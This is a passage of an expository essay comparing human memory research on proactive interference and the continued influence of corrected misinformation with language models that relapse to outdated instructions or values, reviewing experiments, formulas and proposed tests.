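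A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a warehouse closet has a 20% chance of containing paint, and an inspector is right nine times out of ten. If the inspector reports paint, the probability rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. If a second, equally reliable inspector reports that the closet was empty, it falls back to 20%. But someone who hears only the second report should put it at about 3%. So a perfectly consistent reader of both reports would suspect paint more than a control group would. If the second inspector is right only seven times out of ten, the probability after both reports is 49%.

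This calculation assumes two independent reports. In the warehouse story both reports come from Lucas, and most readers would presumably take the second as replacing the first, so they would have no reason to weigh one against the other. Connor Desai and colleagues found that many people accepted the assumptions that would make continued reliance rational, but very few could carry out the full calculation.

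Some people remember a correction but do not believe it. *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by O'Rear and Radvansky that used a story about a minibus accident. The story first describes the passengers as elderly and then retracts this. Over 40% of the people who remembered the correction did not believe it, and they used the old information about as often as people who had never received a correction.

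This kind of doubt is relevant when a user corrects a fact, but much less so when the user asks for euros instead of dollars, because that request is a choice, not a claim that could be false.

### How corrections fade over weeks

The warehouse experiments test people within an hour, so they mostly show corrections that never fully worked. Corrections that work at first can also fade, which Swire-Thompson and colleagues call belief regression. Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky found in 2017 that belief in corrected claims moved back towards its earlier level over time, especially in older adults.

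In the 2022 study, 612 Americans rated how strongly they believed 16 false claims and 16 true ones, from 0 to 10. One of the false claims was that mercury in vaccines can cause harm. Two-thirds of the participants then read whether each claim was true or false, with an explanation and a reputable source. They rated the claims again immediately and a month later, and both times also reported whether they remembered the researchers presenting each claim as true or false.

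| Share of ratings of false claims | Just after the correction | One month later |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the claim | 11.7% | 27.4% |
| Believed it, but remembered the researchers calling it false | 7.0% | 6.2% |
| Believed it, and thought the researchers had called it true | 4.1% | 15.6% |

The increase came from ratings in which people misremembered the correction or were unsure of it. The share in which they remembered the correction but rejected it did not grow. In 78% of the cases where people thought after a month that the researchers had called a false claim true, they had given the right answer just after the correction.

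Swire-Thompson and colleagues measured how much of the correction's effect each person lost. Their index is (*d* – *i*)/(*p* – *i*), where *p* is a person's belief before the correction, *i* the belief immediately after it and *d* the belief after the delay. Someone whose belief falls from 6 to 2 and then rises to 4 scores (4 – 2)/(6 – 2) = 0.5, and has lost half of the effect. About 78% of people scored between 0 and 1, and about 10% ended up believing the false claims more than they had at the start.

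People who remembered the corrections less well after a month had lost more of the corrections' effect. The correlation was 0.58, so memory accounted for about a third of the differences between people, or 66% after Swire-Thompson and colleagues adjusted for measurement error. But the correlation does not prove that forgetting caused all of the change, because a person who still believes a claim may assume that the researchers called it true. The order of the memory and belief questions made no difference to the ratings, but this does not exclude that possibility.

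People who learned that a claim was true also believed it more at first and then less a month later. When the researchers compared true and false claims that people had initially misjudged by about the same amount, belief in the false claims moved back only very slightly more. Much of belief regression therefore seems to be ordinary forgetting of what the researchers said. Of the human findings, this one most resembles a language model's return to dollars, but it may also be the hardest to apply to models, because the exact words of the correction usually remain in the context.

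### What reduces the effect

Ecker and colleagues consider a factual account the most important part of a correction. The account should be plausible, simple and easy to remember, and ideally include an alternative explanation of what happened. In the arson experiment, an alternative explanation helped only partly, since students drew fewer conclusions from the paint but kept mentioning it.

Explaining why a claim is wrong also works better than just denying it. Both main accounts predict this, because the extra detail could help people recall the correction or build it into their mental model. But the effect of a correction can still fade when it includes an explanation. Every correction in the study by Swire-Thompson and colleagues included one, and belief in the false claims still more than doubled within a month.

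Advance warnings help somewhat. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang told people in detail about the continued influence effect before they read a story. This reduced their reliance on the retracted information but did not eliminate it. Inoculation, a more elaborate method, also teaches people to recognise misleading techniques, and *Vaccination against misinformation* (2022) reports that it reduces the effect. Walter and Murphy found average effects of 0.16 for warnings and 0.38 for rebuttals, so warnings seem to be weaker than corrections that address the claim itself.

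It was long unclear whether a correction should repeat the false claim. Repetition could make the claim more familiar and therefore easier to believe, but people may need to have the claim and the correction in mind together to notice that they conflict. Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky (2017, discussed by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo) found that retractions reduced the claim's influence more when they explicitly repeated it. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, a newer study of eye movements during reading, also found that a reminder of the original claim reduced its influence and helped people recall the retraction.

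These results resemble the finding that people resist proactive interference better when they remember both that an answer has changed and what it was before. Ecker and colleagues recommend first warning that a claim is false, then repeating it only once, and ending with the correct information. They also advise repeating the correction later, because its benefit can wear off.

### Signs of continued influence

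A false claim can continue to influence people's reasoning after it is corrected, even if they heard it only once. Lucas reports the paint once, and students in the 1992 experiment relied on that report even when the next message withdrew it. Repetition makes a claim harder to correct, but the continued influence effect does not depend on a long series of earlier claims, unlike the build-up of proactive interference.

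People who show the continued influence effect can usually state the correction when asked. Unless researchers ask, they cannot distinguish the effect from a failure to notice or remember the correction. Given O'Rear and Radvansky's result, researchers also have reason to ask whether participants believe the correction.

People also rely on corrected information more when making inferences than when answering direct questions. When Johnson and Seifert asked the students in their first 1993 experiment what was responsible for the fire, only 13.1% blamed the paint and gas, although 64.5% had referred to them at least once. The result can therefore depend heavily on the question, but these figures do not measure the continued influence effect itself because they include students who never read a correction.

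A language model might show the same pattern. For example, a user says that sales fell in March because a warehouse closed, then says that it never closed. When asked about the warehouse, the model correctly answers that it stayed open, but when asked for an April plan, it recommends renting new storage space. As with the dollar amounts, a tester would also need a version of the conversation without the withdrawn claim for comparison.

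## How the two accounts can be told apart

Proactive interference is a failure to recall the newer item, whereas continued influence can occur even when a person recalls the correction. The two effects may still share a mechanism. *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* describes theories in which a false claim and its correction compete at recall, and repeating the claim gives it an advantage.

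### Remembering that something changed

*Reminders of Everyday Misinformation Statements Can Enhance Memory* (Wahlheim, Alexander and Peske, 2020) links the two effects directly in two experiments on fake news, each with 96 people. Participants saw true and false statements from news websites, then corrections of the false ones. A reminder of the false statement came before some of the corrections. With a reminder, people recalled more of the correct facts and judged more accurately whether what they had recalled was true. The benefit was greater when they remembered both the false statement and that it was wrong.

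The reminders came with labels such as "incorrect", and the labels alone might have helped. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections*, a later eye-tracking study, describes a follow-up in which labelled corrections worked better with reminders than without them.

In *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory*, Kemp, Alexander and Wahlheim (2022) left out the reminders and asked people to recall the false version themselves. In their first experiment, 48 students read headlines such as one claiming that President Obama took fewer vacation days than any other recent president. They later read the true version, which named President Clinton. Whenever they noticed a correction, they had to type the false detail. On the final test they answered questions such as "Which recent president took the fewest vacation days?"

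Overall, the students recalled corrected headlines slightly better than true headlines with no earlier false version (the baseline), but they also gave more false answers to the corrected ones. Kemp and colleagues then examined the headlines whose false version students had recalled while reading the correction. Students did better on these than on the baseline if they remembered both the false version and its correction at the test. Otherwise they did worse, and false details intruded more often.

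*Remembering change* (Wahlheim and Jacoby, 2012) had found the same split with word pairs. Joining the old and new items in one memory would explain the benefit. But recalling the old item also makes it easier to recall later, so it competes more strongly if the person forgets that anything changed. A different study with the same main title (Hertel, Wahlheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the benefit was much smaller when the old and new words were unrelated in meaning.

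These results show that false news can cause proactive interference, but they don't show that all continued influence is proactive interference. People had to recall facts, not reason from them. Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, where they measured belief. They compared corrections that showed only the false headline, only the true one, or both, and tested people again after a week or a month. Showing both reduced belief in the false headlines most durably, and people were best at recognising that those headlines had been corrected. However, people had also spent longer looking at these corrections.

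### Working memory as a common cause

If the two effects share a mechanism, people with a high working memory capacity, who usually experience less proactive interference, should also rely less on claims that have been corrected. Brydges, Gignac and Ecker (2018), in *Working memory capacity, short-term memory capacity, and the continued influence effect*, found this in 216 people. Each standard deviation increase in working memory capacity went with a decrease of 0.36 standard deviations in continued influence. Short-term memory, the ability to hold information without processing it, did not significantly predict continued influence.

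The finding has not held up well. In *Working memory capacity, removal efficiency and event specific memory*, Sanderson, Gignac and Ecker (2021) found that memory for the stories predicted continued influence, but neither working memory capacity nor the ability to remove outdated information from working memory did. They also reanalysed the 2018 data, and the original relationship was no longer significant.

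McIlhiney, Gignac and colleagues (2023), in *Executive function and the continued influence of misinformation*, tried again with 255 students and nine mental tasks. In one task, very similar to a test of proactive interference, students saw 15 words from several categories, such as animals and metals, and reported the last word in each category. Together with two other tasks, it measured how well students updated their working memory, and better updating strongly predicted less reliance on corrected claims (a standardised coefficient of –0.54). The word task alone correlated only weakly with this reliance (–0.19), whereas memory for other details of the stories correlated more strongly (–0.46) than any of the nine tasks. The students who benefited most from a correction may simply have been those who had taken in the story best.

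McIlhiney and colleagues also wanted to test whether people who are good at suppressing automatic responses resist corrected claims better, as the retrieval explanation predicts. They had to drop their three suppression tasks from the main analysis because the tasks did not measure a common ability. These studies therefore leave open whether the two effects have a common cause.

The clearest evidence of a difference is still the arson experiment, in which giving people another cause for the fire made them rely less on the paint but did not improve their memory for the correction. The predictions below are therefore based on the mental-model explanation of continued influence, because the retrieval explanation would lead to many of the same predictions as proactive interference.

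### Predictions for the sales report

A change from dollars to euros is a poor test of the mental-model account. The request for dollars doesn't explain anything, so withdrawing it leaves no gap, and the account predicts that the model will rarely go back to dollars. A better test includes a reason for using dollars. For example, the user could first say that the report is for the New York office and should be in dollars, then say that it is for the Dublin office and should be in euros. The table shows what each account predicts if a tester changes one thing at a time.

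| What the tester changes | Proactive interference | Continued influence |
|---|---|---|
| More earlier currencies, same length | More relapse | No change |
| Earlier instructions more similar to the current one | More relapse | No change |
| More unrelated turns after the correction | No change without a further assumption | Little change |
| Asks which currency applies | Wrong about as often as the reports | Usually right, even when the reports are wrong |
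| Asks for an inference instead of recall | Little difference | More reliance on the old claim |
| **Remedies** | | |
| Deletes the old text | Helps | Helps |
| Restates the current rule | Helps | Helps little |
| Names the withdrawn rule | Harms, unless it links old and new | Helps |
| Supplies a replacement | Helps if it answers the same question | Helps if it explains the same events |
| Gives a reason for the change | Little effect | Helps |
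| Changes the topic or format | Helps | Little effect |

The competition formula predicts more relapse after several changes of currency than after one. The mental-model explanation predicts no difference, because one claim is enough to fill a gap. Saying "dollars" three times is a less useful test than changing the currency several times, because both accounts allow repetition to strengthen the old instruction.

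The two accounts differ on the role of similarity. Cox, Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects*, describe an early experiment by McGeoch and McDonald in which people learned a list of adjectives and then spent a fixed time on other material. The more similar this material was to the list, the more of the list they forgot. That was retroactive interference, but proactive interference should also increase with the similarity between the old claim and the correction. In the mental-model explanation, the old claim's influence depends on whether it supports a conclusion. For example, "New York" could lead a model to use dollars even though it is not a currency.

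**Depth.** Four questions about train times and emails add no new currency, so the competition formula gives the same odds before and after them. In people, proactive interference grows with time, but slowly. Cox and colleagues cite one study that found no increase between 20 and 75 minutes and another that found an increase between 10 minutes and 5 hours. For depth to matter in a model, something else must change. For example, the newest instruction might have an advantage that it loses as it moves away from the end of the context. Continued influence can appear immediately, as it did in students who read the correction straight after the claim. So without an added assumption, neither account predicts that a correction will work at first and then stop working, which is what users complain about.

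One way to tell the accounts apart is to test whether the model can state the correction it fails to follow. A tester can make two copies of a conversation at the same point, ask one which currency applies and ask the other for the next report. Suppose the tester does this 100 times and 30 of the reports are in dollars. If about 30 of the answers are also "dollars", the model is choosing the wrong instruction, as in proactive interference. If only one is, the pattern looks more like continued influence. But the question itself could make the correction easier to find, so a stricter test requires every report to begin with a line naming the current currency. If the model writes "Currency: euros" and then lists amounts in dollars, it has found the new rule and failed to use it. Zhu's coding assistant came close to this when it defined `audit_log` next to a comment saying it was removed.

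Suppose a user says a report is for an American office, then corrects this to Dublin. The user never mentions paper size, but American offices use letter paper and Irish ones use A4. A tester could ask the model which office the report is for, which needs only recall, or ask it to set the page size, which needs an inference. Continued influence predicts that the model will sometimes answer "Dublin" and still choose letter paper. Proactive interference predicts that when the model chooses the wrong page size, it will usually name the wrong office too.

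### What the remedies would show

Deleting the old text should help on both accounts because it removes both the competitor and the withdrawn claim, so an improvement would not show which account is right. Deletion might also fail on both accounts if the tester removes only the user's message, since the model's replies may still contain dollar amounts or conclusions based on New York.

Restating the current rule should help more if the problem is competition than if the model already has the right rule but keeps reasoning from the old claim. In the competition formula, if there is one old currency with strength 1, doubling the strength of "euros" from 3 to 6 raises the chance of choosing "euros" from 75% to 86%.

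The effect of naming the withdrawn rule is harder to predict. "Use euros, not dollars" adds another mention of dollars, which should increase competition between the two currencies. But the studies of remembered change suggest that it may help, because the sentence links the two currencies and shows which one is current. A benefit would therefore be compatible with proactive interference, while harm would be evidence against the mental-model explanation.

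Supplying a replacement gives a sharper test if the tester varies the kind of replacement. Suppose the user says that sales fell in March because a warehouse closed, then withdraws the claim. In one version the user adds that the warehouse was open and had new lighting, and in another that it was open and sales fell because a supplier was late. The lighting is a new fact about the warehouse, so it could compete with the closure, but only the late supplier explains the fall in sales. If continued influence is the problem, the late supplier should help much more. It need not solve the problem completely, since *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* notes that people usually still rely on the old claim to some extent even when they have an alternative.

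Under the continued influence account, a reason can also fill the gap that a correction leaves. "Use euros, because the report is for Dublin" connects the new currency to the office, while "use euros" leaves the model to work out what else has changed. Reasons have no special role under the proactive interference account. A tester should compare a correction that gives a reason with an equally long one that doesn't, because a longer message might help only by attracting more attention.

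Changing the topic should reduce proactive interference, as in the column-order test described earlier. Changing the format, such as asking for a slide instead of a report, is a weaker version of the same test. The new task may be less strongly associated with the old currency, but superficial changes often do little to reduce interference in people. A false belief about the warehouse should persist after either change if it is relevant to the new task.

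### Three explanations that need neither account

**Spread attention.** Each new turn adds text that takes a share of the model's attention. In the earlier example, "euros" had a score of 2.0 and "dollars" 1.5, which gave them weights of 0.62 and 0.38. If the conversation adds 100 tokens with a score of 0, the weights fall to about 0.066 and 0.040, but "euros" still has 1.65 times the weight of "dollars". Spreading attention alone would therefore make the model lose the current rule without favouring the old one. A real model computes attention many times, and the scores can change with position, so the ratio can change too.

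If spread attention is the cause, recall should worsen as the conversation gets longer, even when nothing in it conflicts, and adding competing information without adding length should make no difference. However, *Learning to Forget* cites evidence that competing information matters in addition to distance. The shape of the decline may also help distinguish the two accounts, because *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* associates a gradual decline with diluted attention and a sudden collapse with a winner-take-all contest between items.

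Because a language model continues text, it may imitate its own first sales report, copying the dollar signs without giving any weight to the user's old request for dollars. If so, relapse should increase with the number of earlier reports in dollars and decrease with the number in euros. The model might also bring back details that nobody requested, such as the first report's heading. A tester can check this by changing the old report to euros and leaving the user's request for dollars in place. If the relapse disappears, the old report caused it.

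Training may have made dollars the model's habitual choice for business reports. If so, the model would return to dollars even if nobody had mentioned them, and it should relapse more after a change from dollars to euros than after the reverse. Competition alone predicts no difference between the two directions.

Replacing dollars with yen makes the explanations easier to tell apart, because a model is unlikely to write a sales report in yen out of habit. The table lists the errors to expect in three conversations of the same length.

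| Conversation | Interference | Spread attention | Imitation | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yen, then euros | Yen | No particular currency | Yen | Dollars |
| Yen, then euros, with the old report changed to euros | Yen | No particular currency | None | Dollars |
| Euros from the start | None | No particular currency | None | Dollars |

Several causes could act together. As the conversation grows, attention spread over more text might weaken the effect of the rule about euros, so that the model falls back more often on its habit of writing in dollars. Imitation also overlaps with interference if an old report counts as a competing item. Editing that report would still show whether the user's words or the model's own example contributed more to the errors.

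### Where the analogy is weak

Much of human forgetting involves losing information or access to it. A model's context is a verbatim record that does not decay, so some explanations of the human effects cannot apply to models. Cox and colleagues describe a theory by Baddeley in which memories of both lists weaken over time. The newer list starts out stronger, but the gap narrows, so the older list competes more successfully. The user's two messages about currency do not weaken in this way. The model's trained weights also normally stay fixed during a chat, so it cannot unlearn the old response and later recover it.

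*What Limits Working Memory Capacity?* (Oberauer, Farrell and colleagues, 2016) reviews three explanations for the limits of human working memory: decay over time, a limited mental resource, and interference between items. Decay has no counterpart in a model's context, but the other two do. Attention weights must sum to 1, which resembles a limited resource, and similar items can interfere with each other by competing for that attention. Calling a model's failure a working memory limit therefore does not settle whether it was caused by attention spread across many items or by interference between them.

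A correct answer to a memory question is also weaker evidence of retention in a model than in a person. A person who recalls a correction after ten minutes has kept it in memory, whereas a model that answers "euros" may only have found the word in the text. Researchers should therefore be more cautious about diagnosing continued influence in a model that states the correction and then ignores it than in a person who does the same.

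Asking the question creates another problem, because the answer becomes part of the context and restates the rule just before the next report. Psychologists have a similar problem, since asking people about a correction may remind them of it. A tester can avoid this with a model by asking the question in a separate copy of the conversation. The tester can also delete one message and rerun the rest, which a psychologist can't do with a person's memory.

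## Updated values: interference measured in language models

Of the five kinds of correction, an updated value most closely resembles the word pairs used in experiments on proactive interference, because the old and new values share a cue. Most measurements of interference in language models therefore use long lists of updated values.

### Forty-six keys and up to 400 values each

In a single text, Wang and Sun told each model to keep track of certain keys, such as "visual art", "tools" and "landform", gave it a stream of updates, such as "visual art: Pollock" and later "visual art: Basquiat", and then asked for the current value of every key. The main experiment had 46 keys with 3 to 400 values each, and the score was the share of the 46 final values that the model got right. They shuffled the updates to different keys together, but never put two updates to the same key side by side. They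 also drew new words for each run, so no particular combination of words could explain the results.

Accuracy fell in roughly a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. For example, a model that lost 12 points per doubling would fall from 96% with 4 values per key to 84% with 8, and to 24% with 256. Each early update therefore lowers accuracy more than each later one. Medium-sized and large models both started at 100%. At 400 values per key, the large models were still fairly accurate, while all but one of the medium-sized models had fallen to 0%.

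The wrong answers changed as the number of updates grew. With few updates, most errors were values from just before the final one. With more updates, models also gave much older values and, in a small but growing number of answers, words that had never appeared in the stream. With the most updates, these invented words became common, and many of the remaining errors were values from the first few updates to a key.

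When Wang and Sun presented the updates in strict sequence instead of shuffling them, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain number of updates, then dropped abruptly to nearly zero. Larger models in the same family handled more updates before the drop. The same task can produce a gradual decline or a sudden collapse depending on the order of the list, so the shape of the curve is weak evidence for choosing between diluted attention and a winner-take-all contest as the explanation.

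### Interference or length

More updates also make the text longer. To control for this, Wang and Sun used streams of constant length, with 46 keys and either 125 or 350 values per key, and varied how many keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, scored nearly 100% when reporting two keys and less than 5% when reporting all 46.

Length alone cannot explain that drop. Competition between the old and new values of a single key cannot explain it either, because each key had the same number of old values throughout. The result suggests a second limit, on how many answers a model can look up at once. Wang and Sun think that both kinds of load use up a single limited capacity. They found a similar decline when they made the values longer. With 20 updates per key, every model's accuracy fell below 40% when the values went from one word to ten. That decline may simply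 reflect the difficulty of reproducing ten words run together without a mistake.

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *When Context Changes*. They asked about only one variable and varied its number of old values, using unrelated lines to keep the list at a fixed length. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was nearly perfect when the variable had only ever had one value. The table shows the model's accuracy when the variable also had old values.

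| Lines in the list | 2 old values | 8 old values |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91% | 51% |
| 40 | 85% | 45% |
| 80 | 70% | 38% |

Of the model's 333 errors, 331 were old values of the right variable, which is strong evidence of interference. Attention spread over a longer context can't be the only cause, because extra length barely hurt performance when no values conflicted. But extra length did make the interference worse.

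The number of old values at which a model fails depends heavily on the test. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026), in *Compress and Forget*, also tested Qwen2.5-7B on one item at a time, such as a person's mood or favourite colour. It scored at least 96% with up to 32 successive values and 81% with 64. So the same model failed about half the time with 8 old values in one test and hardly ever with 31 in another. They also found that storing the model's weights at lower precision, a common way to run models on cheaper hardware, lowered its score with 64 values from 81% to 68%.

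### Asking for the first value or the last

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Sourav Chattaraj and Kanak Raj used a similar stream of 46 keys, with 3 to 300 values each. They asked for either the last value of each key, which tests proactive interference, or the first, which tests retroactive interference. Both conditions used the same stream, so any difference had to come from the question.

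With 3 values per key, the 39 models averaged about 94% on both questions. Recall of the first values was still 96% with 50 values per key and 73% with 100. With 300, the models recalled 25% of the first values and only 3% of the last ones.

Chattaraj and Raj summarise each model's performance as the area under its accuracy curve, with a maximum of about 188. All 39 models scored higher for first values than for last ones. The gap averaged 69.5 points but varied widely between models.

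| Model | First value | Last value |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 186.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 178.4 | 170.3 |

OpenAI's o1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. It tied for the best score on first values but ranked 35th on last values. Claude Opus 4.5 performed nearly equally on both, so a large gap is not inevitable in reasoning models.

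Chattaraj and Raj conclude that the two kinds of interference have different mechanisms. One of their main reasons is that model size explained 49% of the variation in scores for first values but only 6% for last values, which was not statistically significant. They also point to differences in the errors, describing failures on first values as passive, with the model finding nothing, and failures on last values as active intrusions of older material.

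### How far to trust the comparison

Errors on first and last values differ less than this description suggests. Among errors on last values, 56.1% were other values of the same key and 42.5% contained no value. Among errors on first values, 46.0% were other values of the same key and 50.8% contained no value. When the models gave a wrong value, it came from the right key about 98% of the time for last values and 93% for first values. Interference can also leave people with no answer, but a model may leave a blank because its output was cut off or didn't follow the required format. Explicit refusals made up 8.6% of the blanks on last values.

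The score of 22.0 for o1, which another reasoning model, o4-mini, also received, is suspicious. A model that got everything right with 3 values per key and nothing right with 10 or more would score ½ × 100 × (log₁₀ 11 – log₁₀ 4), which is also 22.0. It would be very strange for o1 to find every first value in a stream with 300 values per key but not one latest value in a stream with 10. A fault in the test or the scoring seems at least as likely as a weakness in the model. Wang and Sun also had trouble testing reasoning models, and could go only up to about 100 updates because the models' output grew too long.

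Other entries do not add up either:

- GPT-5 has a score of 186.4 for first values but an accuracy of only 38% at the highest load, and with that accuracy its score could be no more than about 182.
- Llama 3.2 3B goes from 0% with 3 values per key to 76% with 300.
- Five quite different models share the same score of 162.5.

These problems especially weaken the claim about size. The companies do not publish the sizes of many of these models, so Chattaraj and Raj relied on estimates. They list GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano at 2,500 billion parameters each, although mini and nano are presumably much smaller. GPT-5 nano and o1 are listed among the largest models and have two of the lowest scores for last values, which would hide any benefit of size. Wang and Sun used 30 open models of known size and found that larger ones resisted proactive interference better. Size and context limit together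 explained 26% of the variation, and the context limit contributed almost nothing.

The studies also differ in which old values intrude. Chattaraj and Raj found that intrusions at the lowest load came mostly from the start of the stream, which they attribute to a bias towards early text. Wang and Sun found the opposite at low loads, and so did Guo and colleagues. When there were four old values, 81% of Qwen2.5-7B's old-value errors were the most recent of the four, and none was the first. The evidence for a general bias towards the earliest value is therefore weak.

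The contrast with people is also weaker than it looks, because it holds mainly when people are tested soon after learning. Chattaraj and Raj acknowledge that the human result depends on the experiment. A stream of 300 values is more like the many earlier lists that Underwood's learners had memorised.

The basic gap between first and last values appeared in every model and is probably real, at least for streams of this kind. A simple explanation may be that later text cannot change what a chat model has stored about earlier text. When the model reads the first value of "visual art", it can already record that no earlier value exists, but it cannot mark any value as the last because it has not yet read the rest. It has to find the latest value after reading the whole stream, by comparing positions while all the old values still compete.

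### Competition as a calculation

The attention formula shows how old values could win even if the model favours the current one. Suppose the current value's attention score is higher than that of each of *n* old values by the same amount, *d*. Its share of the attention that goes to all these values is then

1 / (1 + *n* e<sup>–*d*</sup>).

The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from any model. The last column shows how large *d* must be for the current value to keep 95% of the attention.

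| Old values | Share of attention when *d* = 4 | *d* needed for a share of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 6.9 |
| 300 | 0.15 | 8.6 |

With *d* = 4, the current value always gets about 55 times as much attention as any single old value. The old values outweigh it only when their attention is added together. *Learning to Forget* describes this as stale entries drowning out current ones by "sheer numerical mass". A model that chose the item with the most attention would never make a mistake here. The formula predicts errors only if the old values have a combined effect, for example if the chance of copying a value equals its share of attention.

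Guo and colleagues derive the same formula for a simplified one-layer model that copies values in this way. The formula fits the measured curves reasonably well in one respect. In the middle of its range, each doubling of *n* lowers the share by about 17 percentage points, as in a log-linear decline.

The formula is too simple in other respects. It gives all old values the same score, which would spread the errors evenly among them, but the errors are uneven. Under the formula, unrelated lines should not affect the odds between the current value and the old ones, yet Qwen2.5-7B did worse in longer lists. The formula also treats *d* as fixed. Guo and colleagues point out that a model could avoid the decline if its preference for the latest value grew with the number of old ones, and the last column of the table shows that this preference would not have to grow very fast.

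### The right value is still there

When a model answers with an old value, it may no longer represent the new one, or it may represent the new one but not use it. Guo and colleagues tested this with 1,200 dialogues in which a user changes preferences about meals, music or ways of learning. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to identify the current preference from the state just before the answer. When the model answered with an old preference, the probe gave the current one an average probability of 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82% in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on shuffled labels gave it 3% to 6%.

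The information was therefore present, although this does not prove that the model was using it. In this respect the models resemble people who know both words of a pair but produce the wrong one. The models got even a direct question wrong, which is not the usual pattern of continued influence.

The evidence that attention causes the wrong choice is good for Qwen but weak for Llama. When Qwen answered with an old value, the old values' share of the attention was 19 percentage points higher than when it answered correctly. In Llama the difference was about 1 point, which could be chance. Guo and colleagues also took lists that Qwen got wrong and renamed the variable in the earlier lines to make matching versions that it got right. They then copied the attention keys of the old values from the successful run into the failed one. This closed about half of the gap between the two runs in how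 strongly Qwen preferred the current value. Copying the key of the current value instead made the error worse. Both results would be expected if the old values were drawing attention away from the current one.

### What newer models can do

Recent reasoning models have largely solved the basic task, at least when they report only one item. Guo and colleagues tested several models on 36 long dialogues in which one record, such as the room for a meeting, had 256 old values before the current one.

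| Model | Correct answers out of 36 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 or 4, depending on the instructions |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 |
| GPT-5 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 |

GPT-4o answered all 36 correctly when the record had only one value, so its failures were due to the old values. Asking it to reason in one sentence before answering hardly helped. Wang and Sun found in 2025 that reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones, but the best reasoning models now do better on this task. GPT-5 still got only about half the maximum score for last values when it had to report 46 keys at once. If that score is reliable, the number of keys requested at once still matters a great deal.

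Guo and colleagues also report failures in newer models on a harder task. They wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels between 16 slots, then asked which parcel was now in a given slot. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Nine of Opus's other attempts ran out of space before it gave an answer. Both models got all 40 right when the prompt listed the final contents of the slots.

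This is weak evidence of interference. The answer never appears next to the slot's name in the log, so the model has to work it out by following a long chain of moves, and one mistake is enough to make the answer wrong. In one example, Opus traced the parcel correctly through 210 moves and then misread the next one. All 13 of its wrong answers were parcels that had been in the slot earlier, but with only 16 parcels constantly changing places, almost any wrong answer would be a parcel that had been there before.

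### From lists to conversations

Users rarely change the same thing fifty times. A user who switches from dollars to euros leaves only one old value, and with *d* = 4 the formula gives the new value 98% of the attention. Based on the list experiments and the number of changes alone, a single correction should nearly always hold.

But a conversation may contain many copies of the old value. If the model has written a report with twelve amounts in dollars, and each competes as strongly as the user's original request, the correction has 13 competitors and its share falls to 81%. This is again only an illustration, and the balance would shift back toward the correction once the model had written a report in euros.

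In 120 of Guo and colleagues' preference dialogues, the user changed a preference only once, and the old choice came up again shortly before the question. When it was unclear whether the user was returning to the old choice, Qwen2.5-7B gave the current preference in 27 cases and GPT-4o in 97. When the user said that the old choice was "no longer current", the figures rose to 96 and 117. Much of the apparent interference was therefore due to ambiguity, but Qwen2.5-7B still failed in a fifth of the clear cases.

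In a separate set of 600 dialogues, Guo and colleagues also moved a clearly labelled mention of the old preference from 20–32 messages before the question to 2–8 messages before it. Qwen then gave an old preference in 37% of its answers, up from 15%. GPT-4o never gave one in either case.

Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, come closest to measuring how an update fades after a single change. They studied eight open models on dialogues in which users look for things such as hotels and restaurants and sometimes change a detail. To find out how much a model relied on each mention of a value, they blocked its attention to that mention and measured how its preference between the old and new values shifted. At the turn of the change, all eight models relied more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four of the models relied on the two mentions about equally, and the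 other four relied more on the old one.

The competition account explains fading only with the added assumption that this advantage shrinks, as it did here. But the measurement covers only the original mentions of the two values. A model may also take the new value from a later message that repeats it, so it may still give the new value even when it relies more on the old mention.

Dokme and Heck collected cases in which a model had used an outdated value in a database search, then blocked the model's attention to the place where the user had first given that value. This corrected 17 of 28 errors (61%) in a Qwen model and 47 of 121 (39%) in a Llama model. Blocking random or unrelated text corrected 7–11%. The earlier mention therefore caused a good part of these errors, but most of the Llama model's errors had some other cause or more than one.

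Guo and colleagues found a similar delay in Pythia-160M, a very small model that made enough errors to study in detail. They stopped each conversation at several points and asked the same question. In 39 of 121 failures, the model already preferred the old value right after the update. In the other 82, it began to prefer the old value only later in the conversation. Larger models made too few errors on this test for a reliable comparison.

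Tests that use lists of values reveal little about the continued influence effect, because the model only has to report a value, not draw a conclusion from it. Guo and colleagues came closer to testing this with 24 planning problems, in which a model had to choose a venue or schedule a meeting after the user had revised or withdrawn some of the requirements. Four reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, made 96 attempts each and gave the best possible plan in 88 to 95 of them. The remaining attempts produced no usable answer, so the results showed no sign that outdated requirements had influenced a decision. However, this was a weak test of continued influence, because the withdrawn requirements did not explain anything else in the conversation.

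## Standing instructions that weaken over many turns

An instruction about how to answer applies to every later reply. If a user asks for sales reports in euros and under 100 words, the model could break either rule in each new report. Tests of such instructions measure fading more directly than most of the list experiments, where the model answered only once. In these tests, the model's earlier replies also stay in the context, whether they followed the rule or broke it.

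### Fifty-turn conversations

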